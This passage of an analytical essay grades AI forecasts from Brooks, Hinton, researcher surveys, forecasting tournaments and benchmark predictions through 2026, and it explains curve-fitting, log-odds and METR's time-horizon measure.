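| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 | Right if language models count |

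Brooks did much better than the executives, but he scores himself, as Kurzweil did, and sometimes generously. He concedes that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032. He doesn't count it as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars and they can stop only in certain places. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he files such cases under "hemming and hawing". Most passengers would probably say the service had arrived. Counting language models as a success for his forecasts is also doubtful, since they are a product of deep learning. Brooks admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

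In the same post he declared the prediction about 50 cities correct, a year and a half before its deadline. He reasoned that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not expand fivefold in 2027. By October it had reached 15, so it would need to expand a little more than threefold, which is still unlikely but less so than a fivefold expansion.

A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes before its date, so it counts as right even if the event never happens. Brooks now calls his date for electric cars "probably wildly optimistic", yet he scores it as a success. He gave no probabilities, so no one can check his calibration.

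One of Brooks's newer forecasts was a clearer miss. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he would not be surprised if it never came. By December, Kothari reports, Tesla was running such cars in Austin and Dallas. The deployment is small, and Brooks could argue that it isn't "realistic", but he had clearly expected a longer wait.

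### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years". According to The Decoder, he compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected.

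The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, to 400 radiologists (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The average radiologist salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

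Hospitals did adopt AI. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use it, about three-quarters of them for radiology. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on a Swedish trial with 80,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found at least as many breast cancers as two radiologists working in the usual way, and the AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

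Whether Hinton was wrong therefore depends on what he predicted. AI Forecast Ledger marks him as wrong because demand for radiologists did not fall by 2021. But his prediction that deep learning would "do better" was about capability. By 2021 programs matched or beat radiologists at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, though not across everything that radiologists read, so the five-year version was too early. The ten-year version is harder to score because he didn't specify which scans or radiologists he meant. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis and had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

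His advice was sound only if AI could do much more than analyse images well. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, perform procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. Dhanoa and colleagues found in 2013 that radiologists in Vancouver spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would save 18% of their total working time, but a 22% rise in scans would use up the saving. Faster reading may encourage doctors to order more scans.

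The advice did harm if anyone followed it. The young doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about nine years after college, so students who turned away in 2016 would otherwise be entering a short-staffed profession today.

### How much the deployment gap explains

Brooks thinks people confuse the speed of research with the much slower speed at which new technology spreads through the economy. This confusion accounts for much of the error about radiologists. It also fits Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars, since the company had a working service by 2020 then took six years to reach 15 cities. But limits in the technology also caused part of that delay. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 after safety incidents.

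Tesla had no cars in 2017 that could drive themselves, so delays in getting permission or finding customers do not excuse Musk's promises. In 2025 the company kept staff in its Austin taxis because it did not yet trust the software alone.

Go had no deployment gap, because winning the match was the whole achievement. DeepMind could also have AlphaGo play millions of practice games, in which each result was clear and a loss hurt nobody. Mathematics is similar now that a computer can check each step of a proof, and researchers' forecasts there were also much too late. By contrast, a driving mistake can kill someone, and a doctor may not learn for months whether a scan was misread. Moving every AI forecast made in 2014 to an earlier date would have made the forecasts for Go more accurate and those for cars less accurate.

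## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Coulom, Musk and Hinton each gave a personal view, and writers keep quoting such forecasts partly because they went wrong. A survey includes many researchers' answers to the same question, whether or not they are memorable. Repeating it also shows how opinion changes. The 1972 poll was conducted once, with 67 people, and regular surveys of the field began only in the 2010s.

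### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom used the term in a looser sense, to mean a machine able to do most human professions.

| Group | Asked | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
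|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

Participants in the AGI conferences had the highest response rate of the four groups, supplied 42% of the answers, and gave the earliest median date. Averaging the four groups' medians with equal weight gives 2047 instead of 2040. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences, so many of these respondents knew who was asking.

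The overall median year was 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI and 2075 for a 90% chance. HLMI did not arrive by 2022, but that is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast. Only seven of the 170 respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of 123 voters had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% had said that it would take more than 50 years. That question set a more demanding standard than HLMI, so the difference in results may reflect the wording and the audience more than a change in opinion.

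Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, with 48% of respondents choosing it. 40% chose artificial neural networks, only months after Krizhevsky's network won the ImageNet contest.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four larger surveys. She and her colleagues write to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than to people at meetings about general intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the first two surveys and gives their response rates.

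| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds for all tasks (HLMI) | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the change had no notable effect on opinion.

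Researchers changed their answers about particular tasks much less. On the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Each person gave estimates for only four tasks, so each task had about 250. It seems that a year of surprising products changed researchers' views of machine intelligence in general, but had little effect on what they expected for specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing a song.

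Grace ran the fourth survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and AI Impacts released the results in 2026.

### From three answers to one curve

Nobody in these surveys said "2047". Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and her colleagues turn these into a curve that shows the chance of HLMI by every year. They use the gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival within *t* years is

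*P*(*t*) = 1/(Γ(*k*) *θ*ᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ *x*ᵏ⁻¹ *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*.

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over time, and the factor in front makes it level off at 100%. A computer tries values of *k* and *θ* until the curve passes as close as possible to the three answers.

In 2023, the median answers among respondents asked to name years gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For a respondent who gave these answers, a curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 fits well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points. It also gives 5% within three years, a figure the respondent never stated.

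The next step is to average the curves year by year. Suppose three researchers' curves stand at 95%, 35% and 20% in 2047. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast gives even odds of HLMI by 2047, although two of the three researchers think it will probably come later. Taking the median instead would give 35%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tested how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Such misfits had little effect on the combined result, but switching between the average and the median changed it a lot. When Adamczewski used medians and merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little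 confidence that the median is the better choice.

Combining researchers' forecasts into a single date hides how much they disagree. The middle half of the researchers gave anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2048. Researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree, since only 10% of those Grace and her colleagues asked thought their views on HLMI differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

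### How wording moves the date

In each survey, some respondents forecast when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Within each group, half named years and half gave probabilities. These are the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| Question | Wait until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
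|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 years | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 70 years | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Researchers asked to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks typically answered 2043. Those asked for the probability by a given year typically gave 30% for 2043 and reached 50% only for 2063. After curve-fitting, the two estimates still differed, at 17 and 34 years. Grace and her colleagues don't know which form of the question gets more accurate answers, so they weight both equally.

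The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations is much larger and harder to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be earlier or about the same. Researchers put it 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons without settling on one. The people who forecast occupations had first given dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have pictured employers replacing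 their staff, although the question was about feasibility. Alexander offers the simpler explanation that most respondents work on things like computer vision or robot arms, had no settled view about human-level AI, and made one up when asked.

If he is right, neither 2047 nor 2116 is a very reliable forecast. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is better evidence, because both used the same wording. Adamczewski found signs that other writers report the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, so the public mostly hears the earlier one. Writers also mix up the definitions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the 69-year gap as if the 2023 survey had used Müller and Bostrom's looser definition of HLMI.

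### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues collected the names of everyone who published at the six venues in 2022 and found addresses for 92% of them. They first wrote to two random groups of 1,003 people and offered payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses.

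That leaves 85% who didn't answer, and they may think differently. Suppose that those who answered give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the rest would have said 30%. The figure for the whole field would then be

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%.

The few available checks suggest a smaller bias than that but can't rule it out. Most groups of researchers answered at similar rates, but those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. Respondents who had gone to college in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others did, so the mix of countries in a sample also affects the result.

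Even if everyone surveyed had responded, the respondents would still be people who know AI research but have no particular training in forecasting. The surveys' lists of tasks allow a partial test of how well they forecast.

### Scoring the milestones

Alexander compared the median dates from 2016 and 2022 with what AI had done by about mid-2023. The table lists ten of the 32 tasks and updates the entries for Lego and mathematics to December 2026.

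| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | 2016 right, 2022 too late |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | Both too late |
| Answer easy factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 | 2016 slightly too early, 2022 too late |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | Both too late |
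| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2022 or 2023 | 2016 about right, 2022 too late |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | Both too late |
| Fold laundry to a human standard | 2021 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 | 2016 too early, 2022 not yet due |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 | 2016 too early, 2022 unclear |
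| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | No known case | 2016 apparently too early, 2022 not yet due |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest | Both too late |

In the 2016 survey, Alexander counted six predicted dates that were too early and six that were too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". His list seems to contain seven that were too early, not counting one that missed by half a year, but the numbers of early and late predictions are still about equal. Only one outcome, Angry Birds, fell outside the range to which respondents had given a 90% probability.

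The 2022 survey did much worse. By mid-2023 AI had done 11 of the listed tasks, all before the dates respondents had given. Alexander, who counts nine of these, found eight outside the 90% range. AI had done some of them before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten poker champions in 2019, yet researchers in 2022 put that milestone in 2027. These items are a slightly unfair test, because respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. But Alexander reports that ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

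The earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024, so in mid-2023 no forecast on it could yet have proved too early. The absence of such misses is therefore uninformative, though the large misses on the late side are real. The forecasts most likely to have been too early are those for the two games whose dates have since passed, Angry Birds in 2024 and StarCraft in 2025.

The 2016 survey's success may also have been partly luck. Fifteen of its 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and 16 of the 32 in the 2022 survey were exactly five years away. These round numbers suggest that many people chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a task of medium difficulty rather than working out a date. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical date slipped by three years. Alexander thinks respondents in 2022 partly repeated the same waits, even though the tasks had become much closer. The order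 in which researchers expected AI to do the tasks also had almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which AI did them.

Nine of the 2016 survey's dates that were still open in Alexander's count fell in 2026. AI can already read a passage aloud in a voice that many listeners take for human, so the forecast for that task was somewhat late. Assembling any Lego set and beating the best human runners over five kilometers are harder for machines, and the forecasts for those tasks look too early or about right.

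Several of the grades are open to dispute. Three judges agreed that Pluribus had met the poker milestone, but it never entered the World Series of Poker, a tournament with thousands of players. Alexander counts StarCraft as unconquered, although DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals and in 2019 outranked 99.8% of the players on the game's official server, which is not the same as beating the best players. ChatGPT could write a passable history essay in November 2022, but Alexander dates this milestone to 2023. A language model can also explain its moves in a game fluently even when the explanation has little to do with how it chose them.

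The 2023 list had 39 tasks, and researchers gave all but six of them at least even odds within ten years. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would code a complete website for processing payments, fine-tune a language model on its own, and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician. As of 2026, AI agents can do the first two. The song is harder to score because the result depends on the listeners. So far, the 2023 dates are proving more accurate than the 2022 dates for ordinary software, but not for mathematics.

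### Famous problems in mathematics

Researchers expected AI to reach the mathematics milestones last. In 2023, their combined answers gave AI a 50% chance by about 2045 of proving theorems that a top journal would publish, and by about 2050 of solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median for such a problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey. The date was four years later despite a year of progress, though differences in the sample or in the method of combining answers may account for that.

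The first well-known result came in May 2026, 17 months after that survey, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In October it released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop", as Williams reports.

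The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros carry information about the prime numbers. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the hypothesis would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

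Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as computer code with a four-page note, but no paper. Such code could prove something slightly different from the hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers ruled this out. Experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several proof checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted every step.

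It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge might require an AI to work without such guidance. There may also be a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft among mathematicians for months, and they are still checking it. But OpenAI had separately reached a result on Navier–Stokes two months earlier, so the survey's milestone doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis.

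In December 2024, researchers' median forecast was a wait of about 29 years, but Navier–Stokes was solved after 21 months, about 27 years earlier than forecast. The median alone doesn't show how likely researchers thought such an early date was. In the 2023 forecasts for HLMI, the wait to the 10% date was about a sixth as long as the wait to the 50% date. If the answers about mathematics had a similar spread, researchers saw about a 10% chance of a solution by 2029 or 2030, and a smaller chance by September 2026. That would make the forecast a serious miss, but on only one question, and the 2026 proofs came so close together that they are hardly independent evidence.

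Other people also expected slower progress. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quartile of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and the bottom quartile gave 30%. Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

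Todd says he was wrong because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already solving, and problems that need a new idea. AI researchers probably made the same assumption, and they also seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. In 2023 they expected a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, ten years before one solved a problem like Navier–Stokes, though no robot can yet do an electrician's job.

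## Forecasting tournaments and benchmark scores, 2019 to 2026

AI Impacts paid researchers the same amount whether or not their answers were right, and nobody could check most of the answers for years. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and many of their questions can be checked within a year or two. Their AI questions are often about benchmark scores, because anyone can look them up. Since 2021, experts, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated how fast these scores would rise, although forecasters overestimated progress on several other measures.

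### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. The questions had time horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared these answers with the site's combined forecasts.

Such forecasts on Metaculus spread probability over a range of possible values. For each question, Prieto calculated the share of that probability below the true value. If forecasts are unbiased, these shares should fall evenly between 0% and 100%, and across all 69 questions they did. But benchmark scores tended to be higher than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of AI papers tended to be lower. Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly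 lower than expected, but chance could explain that.

Prieto is wary of concluding that AI improved quickly on tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

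The forecasts were not very accurate. On about 30% of the questions, Metaculus did worse than a forecast that treated every allowed value as equally likely. When forecasters overestimated a result, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. If they had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th, so these forecasts were overconfident as well as too optimistic.

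### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, and MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests. A few computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, while the best AI system at the time scored 6.9%.

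| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that forecasters had considered the MATH and MMLU results extremely unlikely. They had not expected scores on MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and he had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

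The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google published its 50.3% result on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Even so, the score forecast for 2025 was reached three years early.

Hypermind's software also prevented people from giving very wide ranges on some questions. However, Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 without that limit. Samotsvety thought it about 75% likely that the best score would still be below 50.3%.

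Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again, with a median of about 72.5%. Two results are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they show that these scores could still be predicted after the surprises of 2022. In 2022 Steinhardt had guessed from casual conversations that most researchers would do worse than Hypermind. After seeing researchers' written forecasts, he had a higher opinion of their judgment when they had a reason to be careful.

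### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another to change them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results.

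| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, uses new problems each year, so AI systems cannot have seen the answers in training. On this question the experts' Brier score was (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. The same general advances raised AI performance on all four questions, so the results are not independent evidence. But all four misses were in the same direction, and superforecasters missed by more each time.

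Some superforecasters seem to have relied on old information. In the first round, their typical forecast was only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Google's model had just reached 50%. Steinhardt suspects they hadn't heard about that result. They raised their forecasts in the later round, when at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

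Participants also greatly underestimated how much AI companies would spend. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Expecting so little spending gave them a reason to expect slow progress on benchmarks.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

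### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people took part between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised two of the starting scores. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results.

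| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
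| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the result because two errors canceled out. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median well below the result, and those who answered afterward gave one that was too high. OpenAI had measured o3's score itself, and when Epoch AI tested the model later, it scored only about 19%.

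Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Others said the test was hard without checking how fast scores were rising. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents forecast too large a rise because companies were competing for high scores and benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Scores rose by only nine points.

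The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, as revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even a forecast that tripled the correct starting figure would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

Some people also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average over the seven measures, about 77% of these ranges did, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. But only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the result, compared with 87% for SWE-Bench Verified.

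### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its members first forecast FrontierMath scores in the summer of 2025, when the best score Epoch AI had measured was 19%.

| End of year | Experts' median | Public's median | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
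| 2030 | 75% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3% at the end of 2025, so that result was high but unsurprising. The longer-term forecasts were far less accurate. The typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 93% at the end of 2030, but Todd reports that AI reached 94% more than four years earlier.

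But in June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87%. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from better questions and answer keys rather than better models.

In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each and three between them, so the jump from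 one model to the next was partly luck. Todd gives a higher best score, 53% by the end of 2025. On either figure, AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. It first reported the answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave that scenario of happening by 2030. The two are different, because someone can be certain that a party will lose an election and still expect it to get 23% of the vote. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

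### METR's time horizon

Once models answer nearly every question on a test, their scores can't show further progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum, called the time horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

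METR gives models a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long experts take to do them. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1. The model then has a 50% chance at a 12-hour task, a 33% chance at a 24-hour task and an 80% chance at a three-hour task. So its 80% time horizon is three hours, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. People who compare forecasts have to check which of the two a forecaster meant.

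In a survey open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon of AI models. The best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other two forecasts. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track. Forecasts of the 50% time horizon became outdated just as quickly. Planned Obsolescence's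 *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that a forecast its author made in mid-January looked clearly too low by early March.

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. The time horizon would double every seven months as it rose from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, matching the average rate METR had found for the 50% time horizon from 2019 to early 2025. It would then double only about every three years between the end of 2026, when it reached 3.4 hours, and 2030, when it reached eight. The trend up to May 2026 showed no sign of such a slowdown, though one might happen if, for example, companies ran short of money or computing power. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months after the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours around September 2027.

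### Why percentage scores mislead

A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can reflect about as much progress as a rise from 40% to 60%. Most tests have a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As a model steadily improves, its score therefore rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

To put these changes on a common scale, forecasters can convert a score into odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. If *p* is the score as a fraction,

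odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) and log-odds = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by the same factor. Raising a score from 2% to 4% increases the odds from 0.0204 to 0.0417, a factor of 2.04. The same step takes a score from 10% to about 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, and from 90% to 95%.

Suppose a new benchmark's best score rises from 2% to 4% in its first year. One forecaster expects it to rise two more percentage points each year, and another expects the odds to keep growing by the same factor each year.

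| Years after launch | Same rise in points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | 86% |

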